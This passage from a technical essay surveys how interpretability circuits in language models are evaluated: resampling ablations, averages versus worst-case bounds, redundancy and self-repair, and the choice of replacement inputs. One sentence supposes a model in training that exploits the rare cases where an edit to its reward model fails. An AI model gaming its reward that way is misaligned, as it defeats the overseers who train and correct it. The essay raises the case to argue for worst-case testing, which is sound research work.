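The pairs must be independent, but the million pairs in the main experiment were not. Each clean prompt appeared in 1,000 of them, so one unusual prompt could account for 1,000 high divergences. The researchers suggest treating the data as 1,000 independent samples, though they consider this too pessimistic. That gives 93% confidence for the 99th percentile. A million independent pairs would almost certainly include the rare trigger, but 1,000 clean and 1,000 replacement inputs have only a 2% chance of containing it, however the experimenter combines them.

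A bound on a percentile limits how many pairs can exceed a certain level, but not by how much, so it doesn't bound the maximum. In the trigger example, resampling changes nothing in 99.998% of pairs, so even the 99.99th percentile is 0, while the largest change is 10. The gap is smaller in the matched results for indirect objects, where the 99.99th percentile is 5.34 and the largest change among the 100 pairs above it, out of a million, is 8.83.

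### Later work on individual inputs

Later studies confirm that circuit scores vary widely between inputs, but they reach different conclusions about how much this matters. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that a component's measured effect on single inputs varies so much that they describe it as a random variable rather than a fixed property of the component. They also found that methods for finding circuits inherit and amplify this variability, so small changes in the data can produce very different circuits. They want researchers to routinely report how stable their results are.

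Wu and colleagues think the variation in scores is mostly harmless. They score a circuit by its *unfaithfulness*, |1 − Q′/Q|, where Q is how far the full network's output shifts between the replacement prompt and the clean prompt, and Q′ is the same shift when only the circuit responds to the clean prompt. A perfect circuit scores 0. For most prompts from one template in the verb task, the score was low, but for one prompt it reached about 20, even with a circuit found specifically for that prompt. The score was 0.267 with 31 connections and rose to around 80 as they added more. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a high score means the circuit is missing parts.

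These scores were extreme because Q was close to zero for those prompts. If the full network's output shifts by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the unfaithfulness is 20, although the two shifts differ by only 0.2. When Wu and colleagues measured the difference without dividing by Q, it tended to be larger on prompts where the network's behaviour was strong. The prompts that looked worst on one measure were therefore often among the best on the other. They also found that as the behaviour weakens, the contribution of the most important connections shrinks more than that of the rest, so the excluded connections account for a larger share of what remains.

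This is a serious objection to ranking inputs by a ratio, but it doesn't account for the failures that *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* reports. The paper uses KL divergence, which does not divide by the size of the behaviour, and in the worst indirect object cases the circuit assigns high probability to a different answer from the full network's.

Scoring different kinds of input separately can also reveal failures that an average hides. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) measures how often a circuit makes the same choice as the full network, with one score for prompts the network gets right and another for prompts it gets wrong. On Wang and colleagues' prompts, a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with GPT-2 small 99.3% of the time without reproducing any of its errors. The overall score is therefore almost useless for understanding those errors.

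Research has also moved from sampling bad cases to ruling them out. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that circuits checked only on sampled inputs were substantially less robust than circuits of similar size with a certified bound.

### The case for averages

Most circuit research is about why a network does well on a certain kind of input, and an average is the natural measure of that. Training minimises average loss, and behaviour that occurs on one input in 100,000 contributes very little to that average, so an explanation can omit it and still account for nearly all of the network's performance.

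The strict alternative is to require that resampling never changes the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found this unworkable for modern networks. A researcher would have to either restrict the inputs severely or count nearly every component as important, and the second option would produce an explanation no simpler than the network.

Beckers and colleagues argue that leaving out rare cases is often the purpose of a simplified model. Someone who sets a room to 70°F does not consider that superheating one corner and freezing the rest could produce the same average. A model of room temperature would make bad predictions in that case, but this is no reason to reject it. Beckers and colleagues therefore propose weighting each detailed way of carrying out an intervention by its probability. The same reasoning applies to resampling, which can pair activations in ways that would hardly ever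 occur in normal use.

Even the difference between averages has legitimate uses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a study of how a network answers questions such as "Which animal is bigger?" Some components will favour whichever animal's name is more common in text, regardless of the animals' sizes. If the dataset also asks which animal is smaller, this preference helps on one question and hurts on the other, so its effects cancel out in the difference between averages. The effects of components that store facts about animals remain. Both kinds of component would look important if measured by the average change.

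Averages can also be estimated from relatively few samples. The uncertainty in a sample mean is about the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. For the matched indirect object pairs, the standard deviation was 0.53, so 1,000 independent pairs are enough to estimate the mean of 0.59 to within about 0.03 with 95% confidence. This calculation does not depend on the number of possible inputs or the size of the network, although each run of a larger network takes more compute. No sample of practical size gives a comparable guarantee for the maximum.

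These arguments hold only if inputs keep coming from the distribution the researcher sampled. That condition fails when something selects inputs for their effect. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give the example of researchers who edit a reward model, the network that scores another model's behaviour during training, to bring it closer to human values. The model in training might then find and exploit the cases where the edit fails, however rare they were in the tests. Redwood Research similarly envisaged using improved versions of causal scrubbing to assess arguments that a model would behave badly in situations too rare for random sampling to find. Where rare failures matter, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest measuring the largest unexplained effect instead of the average.

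## Removing parts one at a time, together and in combination

The result of a resampling test depends on the inputs and on which components the experimenter ablates together. A researcher whose explanation leaves out twenty heads might see no effect when ablating them one by one, or no effect when ablating all twenty at once. These results support different claims, and neither claim implies the other.

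Two toy networks show how. In the *redundant network*, components A and B detect the same feature of the input. Each outputs 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and the network outputs the larger of the two. Every clean input has the feature and no replacement input does. In the *cancelling network*, components C and D both read a number z, which is 1 or −1 equally often. C outputs z, D outputs −z, and the network adds both to the rest of its output. The table gives the mean squared change in the output.

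| What the experimenter ablates | Redundant network | Cancelling network |
|---|---|---|
| Either component alone | 0 | 2 |
| Both, with one replacement input | 1 | 0 |
| Both, with separate replacement inputs | 1 | 2 |

In the redundant network, A and B each look unimportant when ablated alone because the other still outputs 1, but ablating both changes the answer every time. In the cancelling network, ablating C alone leaves z′ − z, which is wrong by 2 half the time. Ablating both components with the same replacement input leaves z′ − z′, which is zero, as it was before ablation.

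The redundant network passes the single ablations only because every clean input has the feature. On a clean input without the feature, replacing A's activation with one from an input that has it would change the output from 0 to 1. No way of combining A and B would pass on both kinds of clean input, because when A is 1 and B is 0, the network would have to output 1 if the clean input has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A network with three copies and a majority vote would pass on both.

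Circuit studies often test only one direction. For example, Wang and colleagues' clean prompts always repeat a name, while their replacement prompts never do. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) recommends testing both directions by ablating a component when it is active and inserting a high activation when it is not.

Redundancy and cancellation also differ in whether the single effects add up to the joint effect. In the cancelling network they do. Ablating C changes the output by z′ − z, ablating D changes it by the opposite amount, and ablating both changes it by the sum, zero. In the redundant network the single effects are both 0, but the joint effect is −1. This −1 is an *interaction*, the part of a joint effect that the single effects do not account for. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses a standard result to extend this to any number of components. The effect of ablating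 a set is exactly the sum of its single effects, its pairwise interactions, its three-way interactions and so on, and single ablations measure only the single effects.

### One replacement input or several

The cancelling network passes the joint test only if C and D receive the same z′. With separate replacement inputs, their sum becomes z′ − z″, and replacing both components does as much damage as replacing either one alone.

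An experimenter could use one replacement input for all the unimportant activations in a network, a separate one for each important node they feed, or a separate one for each activation. Redwood Research considers all three experiments reasonable, but says they test subtly different hypotheses. By default, it uses a separate input for each important node, although a hypothesis can require a single input for everything.

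One reason not to go further is that the result would then depend on how someone divides the network into components. C and D fail when they are given separate inputs, but a single component that outputs their sum passes because its output is always zero.

Redwood Research's other reason for sharing an input by default is to keep the scrubbed network's inputs "somewhat reasonable", with some of the correlations they have in ordinary data, though it is not sure which correlations matter. If every component had a separate input, the loss would often be high unless the researcher added claims about which components need matching inputs, so sharing an input makes hypotheses simpler to write.

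Under the default, C and D in the cancelling network share a replacement input because both feed the final sum, so the pair passes. If they fed two different important nodes and cancelled further downstream, they would receive separate inputs and the pair would fail. A shared input can also be the harsher test. In the redundant network, if half of the replacement inputs had the feature, ablating A and B would change the answer half the time with a shared input, but only a quarter of the time with separate ones.

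As with two paths that cancel, a pass is the right result if the claim covers only C and D together. It does not show that C alone is unimportant, because deleting only C would break the network.

### Backups in the indirect object circuit

The best-known redundancy in a real language model is in the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads together, expecting to disable the behaviour, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their path patching on the ablated network and found that other heads were now producing the answer. They called the eight strongest of these heads backup name movers. Four closely resemble name movers, two copy both names equally, and two favour the repeated name. The negative name movers also lowered the right answer's logit by less than before, and one of them began to raise it.

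The MLP layers show a similar gap between single and joint results. Ablating any one of the eleven layers after the first did little harm, but ablating all eleven changed the average logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so the wrong name received the higher logit on average. This is weaker evidence of redundancy, because eleven small losses could add up, and a network with eleven layers fixed at their means is far from any state that occurred in training.

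On the prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. To check that the backups were responsible for the recovery, the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their original activations, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

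The paper also proves that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact network. Both can have the same activation and the same gradient, and ablating either one alone can have no effect. The researchers therefore measure each head's effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, then rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking identified the eight backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an average score of only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on disrupting the network.

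The method's main limitation is that the researcher must already know which heads the backups support. Results are also weaker outside this circuit. Growth in effect correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of head, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had caused GPT-2 small to develop backup components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind trained without dropout. They resampled one attention layer at a time while the model recalled facts. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer as a result. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. Researchers now call such compensation *self-repair*.

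Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text instead of a narrow task. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If resampling a head removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3. They found this self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the network overcompensated and the logit rose.

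Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup component. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its overall size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number, which amplifies what remains. Suppose the correct logit is 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5, and the amplification is 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. They trace another part to small groups of MLP neurons that partly erase a head's contribution and stop doing so when the head is ablated.

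Ahmad and colleagues argue that this kind of release explains self-repair in general. They studied four instruction-tuned models judging statements true or false, and varied the strength of an upstream signal from its normal value, through zero, to the value for the opposite answer. Of the 81 downstream units they tested, 68 responded roughly linearly, whereas a backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal becomes weak enough and then rise. Of those 68, 52 opposed the signal. Such a unit already counteracts the signal in the intact network, and removing the signal removes that counteraction. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

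If the response is linear, the amount of compensation observed depends on the type of ablation. Replacing the signal with its value for the opposite answer changes it twice as much as setting it to neutral, so it produces twice the compensation. With random resampling, the amount varies from draw to draw.

The evidence favours a gradual backup response over an all-or-nothing one. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the backups contributed something even before the researchers removed any name movers, and contributed more as more were removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Pythia-410M, where the researchers removed ten retrieval heads (which fetch information from earlier in the text) one at a time. The backup response grew while the heads that suppress copying weakened almost to zero. But the backups barely responded when the researchers cut only the direct connections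 from the retrieval heads to selected later heads. The trigger must therefore reach the backups by other routes, so a simple direct link between two units does not explain their response. Ahmad and colleagues also tested only one task, so it is too early to generalise their account.

Whatever the mechanism, when a test of unimportance finds that ablating one component has a small effect, the component may do little, or other components may have compensated.

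### The completeness test

Ablating the whole unexplained part at once does not solve this problem, because a circuit consisting of A alone passes the test in the redundant network. In a network where five identical components vote, a circuit of any three of them also passes.

Wang and colleagues designed their *completeness* test for this case. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full network and C the circuit. The experimenter chooses a subset K of the circuit, removes it from both the circuit and the full network, and computes

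incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

A complete circuit should have a low score for every K. In the redundant network, we can use the output as F. If the circuit contains only A, removing A makes the circuit output 0, but the full network still outputs 1 because of B, so the score is 1. If the circuit contains both A and B, the score is 0 for every K.

Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that leaves out the backups, the negative name movers and three other heads. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full network's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46, so the simpler circuit would have been the better explanation on faithfulness alone. But it was less complete. When random subsets or whole classes of heads were removed from both the simpler circuit and the full network, the full network did much better. The gap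 was small for the 26-head circuit on the same kinds of test.

The simpler circuit's good faithfulness score is also a real example of cancellation. Removing the two negative name movers from the 26-head circuit raises the logit difference from about 3.10 to 4.07. Also removing the other eleven heads lowers it to within 0.1 of the full network's 3.56.

The 26-head circuit then failed a harder version of the test. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads with a high incompleteness score, building each set one head at a time and choosing from ten random candidates at each step. The highest score was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Both circuits did about equally badly. The sets mixed heads from different classes, such as two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, so it was hard to tell from them what was missing.

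*Conditional Co-Ablation* applied a related test to one chosen subset, the three name movers, comparing how much their removal changed the logit difference in the circuit and in the full network. The discrepancy was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.30 for the documented circuit. When the eight heads whose effects grew most were added to the circuit without backups, the discrepancy fell to 0.24. Adding eight random heads instead left it at about 0.50.

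### What a sample of combinations can bound

Checking every subset soon becomes impossible. Each component is either ablated or not, so n components have 2ⁿ subsets, including the empty one.

| Components | Subsets | Time at 1,000 tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 26 | 67,108,864 | 19 hours |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 12 days |
| 144 | about 2 × 10⁴³ | about 7 × 10³² years |

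Even the first row is an underestimate, because each test needs many pairs of inputs. Testing only pairs of components takes much less computation, since GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, but it misses any effect that requires removing three or more components.

Random sampling can bound the share of subsets that cause damage. If 299 random subsets are all harmless, an experimenter can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all subsets are harmful. With 20 components, about 10,000 subsets could still be harmful. Wang and colleagues tested ten random subsets, and from ten low scores they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of all subsets have high scores. Their random and greedy results are therefore compatible.

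Redundancy among many components is especially easy to miss. If damage occurs only when ten particular components are all ablated, a random subset that includes each component with probability one half contains all ten once in 1,024 draws on average. A test of 299 such subsets would miss the damage about three times in four.

In AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) instead use random subsets to bound the effect of any single component that a faster search may have missed. The search estimates every component's effect from gradients, then checks the highest-ranked components by ablating them. Ablating every component is often impractical. For example, a 1,024-token prompt in a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position.

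The gradient estimates can miss important components, partly because a component may push the answer one way directly and the other way through later components. If these effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make the total appear close to zero. One neuron that the estimates badly underrated had a direct effect 12.2 times as large as its total effect.

To bound the effects of components the search missed, the experimenter repeatedly draws a random subset, including each component with probability p, and ablates the whole subset. The same runs are used to estimate every component's effect, by subtracting the average effect of the subsets that exclude it from the average effect of those that include it. A statistical test then gives an upper bound on the average effect of any remaining component, at a chosen confidence level. In one example, the bound fairly quickly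 reached the largest effect the search had missed. In another, where the search had missed nothing large, the bound kept falling as the sample grew.

The method assumes that effects approximately add up. If components interact in pairs, the expected estimate is

single effect + p × (sum of the component's interactions with all the others).

In the redundant network, A has a single effect of 0 and an interaction of −1 with B, so its estimate is −p. This is clearly visible at p = 0.5 but almost indistinguishable from zero at p = 0.01. Raising p reveals more of the redundancy that single ablations miss, but makes the estimates of single effects less accurate.

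A bound on each component is also a weak bound on all of them together. If 10,000 components each have an effect of at most 0.001, their joint effect could be as large as 10 even without interactions, and interactions could make it larger. Because the bound is on an average effect, it also misses effects that change direction between inputs, such as that of C in the cancelling network. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that averaging also misses components that matter on only one prompt, and they found some, including ones that responded only to a particular name.

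## How the result depends on the inputs used for resampling

Resampling removes only the information in an activation that differs between the clean input and the replacement input. If both are English sentences that stop just before a name, the resampled activation still indicates that the text is English and that a name comes next. A component that supplies only this information will look unimportant because resampling leaves the information in place. In the earlier experiment on numbers in GPT-2, replacing one number with another hid the contribution of heads 5.6 and 6.1, but using random noise revealed it.

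The choice of replacement inputs can change the score tenfold. Suppose a component outputs s + t, where s is 3 in English text and −3 in French, and t is 1 or −1 depending on which of two people the text mentions. All four combinations are equally likely, and the network's output is the component's activation. The score is the mean squared change in output from resampling, which is twice the variance of the terms that resampling changes. If replacements come from all the texts, the score is 2 × (9 + 1) = 20. If they always match the clean text's language, s never changes and the score is 2 × 1 = 2. The score is also 2 if the experimenter uses only English texts, so that test would reveal nothing about s, the larger term.

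### Three kinds of replacement for one task

The table uses the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" as an example of the indirect object task. It shows how the circuit has to compute more as the replacement inputs become more varied.

| Replacement inputs | Example | What stays in place | What the circuit has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence with other names | "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for" | Grammar, place, object, positions of the names | Which name occurs twice, and the name to output |
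| Other sentences of the same kind | "Then, Paul and Anna went to the garden. Kate gave a drink to" | That someone is giving something and a name comes next | Also where this sentence's names are |
| Arbitrary text | "The committee will publish its annual report in" | Only what nearly all text has in common | Also that a person's name should come next |

Even "other names" can mean several different experiments, and Heimersheim and Nanda list the main ones. "Alice and Bob … Alice" changes the names but keeps the pattern, so resampled activations can still indicate that the first person mentioned is the one who occurs twice. A head that carries only this information would look unimportant. "John and Mary … Mary" keeps the first two names in place but changes which one is the answer. "John and Mary … Alice" removes the repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest changing every name, as in "Alice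 and Bob … Charlie", to find and confirm all the relevant components.

A circuit that scores reasonably well with the inputs in the table's first row can score poorly with those in the second. In uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, the average KL divergence for the same indirect object circuit in the same network rose from 0.59 with matched prompts to 5.15 when any prompt could replace any other. Wang and colleagues had claimed only that the circuit works when the rest of the network receives the same template with different names.

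If the replacement input were arbitrary text, the circuit would also have to predict that a name comes next, but the usual score, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", would not show whether it did. A component that raises the logits of all names equally does not affect this difference, so removing it would change the KL divergence but not the score. Mueller and colleagues therefore say that the measure defines the task, just as the replacement input does.

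Heimersheim and Nanda recommend changing the input narrowly when exploring a network and widely when confirming a circuit. A confirmatory test needs replacement inputs that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

### The choices behind the 87% score

Miller and colleagues studied how much a circuit's score depends on decisions that researchers often treat as details. They describe an ablation by six choices, shown here with the options Wang and colleagues used when they got their score of 87%.

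| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the components | Layers, heads, neurons and others | Heads |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, noise or resampled | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only those outside the circuit | Those outside the circuit |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one | Corrupt a clean run |
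| Set | The circuit or everything else | Everything else |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. Some of the differences affect how strict the test is. For instance, restoring a circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run lets clean information reach the output through connections that the circuit excludes, whereas corrupting everything outside the circuit in a clean run does not.

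They then retested the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When they instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the score rose substantially. The test closest to the original hypothesis, which ablated connections and took the circuit's token positions into account, had a median score well above 100%. A score above 100% is also a mismatch, because it means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full network does.

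Ablating with resampled values gave lower scores than ablating with means, though the difference was statistically clear only for nodes (p = 0.00001), not for edges. Ablating the excluded heads at every token position, including those where they matter according to the circuit, also lowered the score. The circuit scored higher on prompts that mention the repeated name first, as in "John and Mary … John", than on prompts that mention it second. Its score rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the means.

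The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage is calculated. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before calculating a percentage. Suppose the full network's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. On the real data, averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores.

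Under any one method, scores varied widely between prompts. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was as wide as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Scores that extreme suggest that the full network's own logit difference was close to zero on those prompts, but this less easily explains the wide interquartile range. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual prompts.

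They found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. When they ablated edges, the docstring circuit scored much better with means than with resampled values. The other circuit is from Pythia-2.8B, which has to name which of three sports an athlete plays. When every activation was replaced with its mean, the network was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When every activation was resampled, it was right 0% of the time, because each replacement prompt named an athlete from a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. The original study was looking for where the network recalls the fact, not for a complete circuit, so this result does not refute it.

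*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* provides more recent figures. On its scale, 0 is the score with everything ablated and 1 is the full network's score.

| Circuit | Mean | Resampled | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, published by Wang and colleagues | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| Docstring, published | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring, found by a gradient-based search | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

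The published circuits score higher with means than with resampled values, while the automatically found circuit does the opposite. Selection probably explains part of this difference, because the researchers had picked the automatically found circuit for scoring at least 0.85 under resampling on separate data.

Ablating edges instead of nodes can also either raise or lower a circuit's score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two tests of circuits that copy a repeated sequence. One keeps only the connections that the search selected, and the other keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher on the second test. The edge-level test gave the lower scores in that study, but it gave the higher scores on the indirect object task.

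### A connection that carries only position

Nobody knows the right circuit in a trained network, so it is hard to tell which of two conflicting scores is wrong. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr models, which are tiny transformers compiled from a written program instead of trained. One of them computes, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are x. For "y, x, z, x, w" it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

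Only one attention head and one MLP layer contribute to the output. The head receives the MLP layer's activation and also has a direct connection from the input. It uses this connection only to get the position of each character, which it needs to select the characters so far.

Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation:

- **Zero ablation** deletes the positions, so the network fails and the circuit must include the connection.
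- **Resample ablation** inserts the activation from another string. The third character is still in third place, so the output doesn't change and the circuit can omit the connection.

By the same reasoning, a mean taken separately at each position would preserve the information, while a single mean over all positions would destroy it.

The paper that introduced ACDC compared three automatic search methods and counted this connection as part of the correct answer. All three use or approximate resampling, which doesn't reveal that the connection matters, so they appeared to make mistakes when they left it out. Miller and colleagues removed the connection from the answer key and adapted the other two methods, which had scored nodes, to score edges as ACDC already did. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly. Each answer key is correct for a different kind of ablation. The original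 includes the means of keeping track of position because zero ablation removes that information, while resampling leaves it in place.

### Combinations that the network never produces

More varied replacements test more of an explanation, but they also mix activations that fit together less well. For example, if the fifth token is a name in one template and a verb in another, resampling can leave some activations at that position encoding a name and others a verb. If the output then changes, the circuit may be missing something, or the later layers may be responding to a combination that no text would produce. Li and Janson think researchers prefer closely matched pairs mainly to avoid such contradictions. However, a matched pair leaves more information in place.

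Grant and colleagues tested three common ways of altering a network's activations and found that all three moved the activations away from their natural distribution. Some of these divergences are harmless because they do not affect later layers. The researchers call others "pernicious" because they activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

Grant and colleagues give the example of a small network that takes four numbers as input and has three hidden units. The third unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the other two, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 on all four natural inputs, which are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The network adds the outputs of its three units and classifies the input as A if the total is positive. Grant and colleagues added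 the average difference between the classes to each class B input. The network then classified both as A, as intended, but for the first input the change came entirely from the third unit, which is normally inactive.

Resampling can activate the same unit. The input (1, 0, 1, 0) has a total of 0.25, and (0, 1, 1, 0) has a total of 0.5. Replacing the second number in the first input with the second number in the other gives (1, 1, 1, 0), which never occurs naturally. The third unit then outputs 1, and the total rises from 0.25 to 2, four times the highest natural total. More than half of this change comes from a unit that plays no part in how the network processes real inputs.

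An intervention's effects may also depend on context. In an extended version of the network, the same altered activation leaves the answer unchanged in some contexts and switches it to a third class in others. Grant and colleagues therefore suggest testing interventions in several contexts and reporting how far the activations have moved from their natural distribution.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the networks that score other models' outputs, automates part of this. It fits a normal distribution to each component's ordinary activations and flags any inserted activation more than 2 units from the mean, on a scale that adjusts for the component's natural variation. The check has limited value for resampling, because a resampled activation is typical for its own component and the problem lies in its combination with the other components' activations. The threshold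 also looks too low for components with many dimensions. On this scale, the average squared distance of an ordinary activation from the mean equals the number of dimensions, so with only ten dimensions about 95% of ordinary activations would exceed the threshold.

Grant and colleagues propose penalising divergence from natural activations when training methods that learn which directions of an activation to swap. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones with no loss of accuracy. This approach does not directly apply to resampling whole heads, which involves no training. Grant and colleagues also say they have no principled way to classify a divergence as harmful for any given claim.

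The wrong answers sometimes indicate the cause of a failure. When the docstring circuit predicts "file", a word found only in the replacement prompt, an incoherent mixture of activations is unlikely to be the cause, so that failure counts against the circuit.

### Matching inputs that are hard to find

Causal scrubbing avoids some contradictions by requiring swapped inputs to share a claimed feature, but few inputs can be swapped when that feature is specific. Suppose we hypothesize that a head represents both names in an indirect object prompt, in order. With 100 possible names, there are 9,900 ordered pairs. In a dataset of 10,000 random prompts, each prompt has about one partner with the same pair on average, and 36% have none. If we hypothesize that the head also represents the object, and there are eight possible objects, 88% have none. The only permitted replacement for these prompts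 is the prompt itself, so the swap changes nothing and doesn't test the hypothesis.

Templates solve this problem for artificial tasks, because an experimenter can generate as many matching prompts as needed. Li and Janson point out that suitable pairs may be difficult or impossible to construct for other tasks, especially for more general behaviours. Mueller and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they built *MIB*. For simple questions about the colours of objects, they could change the object, the colour, or the format of the answers. School science questions vary too much in wording to share a template, so for those Mueller and colleagues changed only the order of the answers and the symbols that label them.

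Random sampling can also produce many uninformative pairs, even when matches are plentiful. Suppose a test checks the claim that a component represents whether the last digits of a sum produce a carry, as they do in 17 + 25. With random digits, 45% of sums produce a carry, so in about half of random pairs, either both sums carry or neither does. Swaps within those pairs can't show that the component changes the answer when the carry changes. Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling may underrepresent or exclude crucial cases, and they choose their pairs to avoid this.

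### Part of the question, or a flaw in the test?

Miller and colleagues hold that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. In their view, a set of prompts has no best circuit until someone specifies what replaces the excluded activations and how to measure the result. A researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name should use zero ablation. One who wants to know how the network picks the right name, given that it will output one, should replace activations with their means over similar prompts. Scores then conflict because the experiments address different questions, and the remedy is to describe each experiment precisely.

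This is convincing for the Tracr model, where we can say exactly what information each ablation preserves and predict the result. It is less convincing for some of Miller and colleagues' other findings, because using more prompts to compute a mean, or averaging percentages instead of logit differences, changes the score without changing what the circuit has to supply.

Méloux and colleagues treat this dependence as a reliability problem. They corrupted inputs to GPT-2 small with nine strengths of random noise, from 0.01 to 5, and the resulting circuits changed with the strength. Agreement between circuits was most erratic at a strength of around 0.2. They conclude that current methods don't recover a unique mechanism, but a structure that depends on the researcher's choices. They recommend varying the replacement and reporting how much the circuit changes.

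One of their comparisons suggests that the two positions are closer than they seem. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the greater-than task, a search using means found a circuit with 28 connections, and one using paired replacements found a circuit with 16. The overlap, measured as shared connections divided by all the connections in either circuit, was only 0.571, but this equals 16/28, so the smaller circuit must lie entirely within the larger one. The two circuits also disagreed with the full network about equally often, on 19% and 20% of inputs. A low overlap score can therefore mean that one kind of replacement leaves more information in place and so requires fewer connections, rather than that the searches found unrelated mechanisms.

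*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a protein model that detects repeated sequences. The researchers searched for circuits using several ways of corrupting a sequence, then tested each circuit under the other corruptions. The circuits shared a core set of components, and the choice of corruption changed their size more than it changed the mechanism they described.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives another reason not to infer too much from structural differences. It extracted 75 circuits for the copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits differed between common and rare tokens, but also between repeated searches on tokens of the same frequency. In every model but the smallest, a core shared by most of the frequency conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers checked that their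 methods could detect a real difference by training small transformers to use two separate rules. The circuits in those models did differ in function.

Because the result depends on the inputs, testing with one replacement distribution doesn't justify calling something "the circuit" for a task. A claim that names its replacement distribution avoids this problem. Testing the same circuit under several distributions can help separate the two explanations for a changed score. If a component drops out of the circuit when the replacements become more similar to the clean inputs, it should be carrying information that the replacements and clean inputs now share. If it isn't, the change probably comes from the search or the arithmetic.

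### What benchmarks fix

*MIB* fixes the replacement inputs in its dataset so that every submitted circuit faces the same test. For arithmetic, the standard replacement is the same question with random numbers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) used these pairs to score every entry in a competition where three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also uses these pairs to compare its method with earlier ones on Llama 3.1.

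Fixing the prompt pairs makes methods comparable, but the choice of pairs also determines which parts of the network go untested. For the indirect object task, *MIB* replaces only the second mention of the repeated name. In one prompt, Nick and John visit a car dealership and Nick then offers someone a nail; in the replacement, "Bob" offers the nail. Wang and colleagues instead used replacement prompts with three new names. These language models process each position using only the text up to that point, so every activation before "Bob" is identical in the two *MIB* runs, and replacing it has no effect. In Wang and colleagues' account, previous token heads copy information about the first "Nick" to the next position. Because that position comes before "Bob", a circuit could leave out this step without lowering its *MIB* score.

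The science questions have the same limitation. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* uses the version of these pairs that changes only the answer symbols, for example from A, B, C and D to 1, 2, 3 and 4. The question comes before the first symbol, so the activations at its positions stay the same. A circuit can score well by connecting the right answer to its symbol, even if it leaves out the components that process the question.

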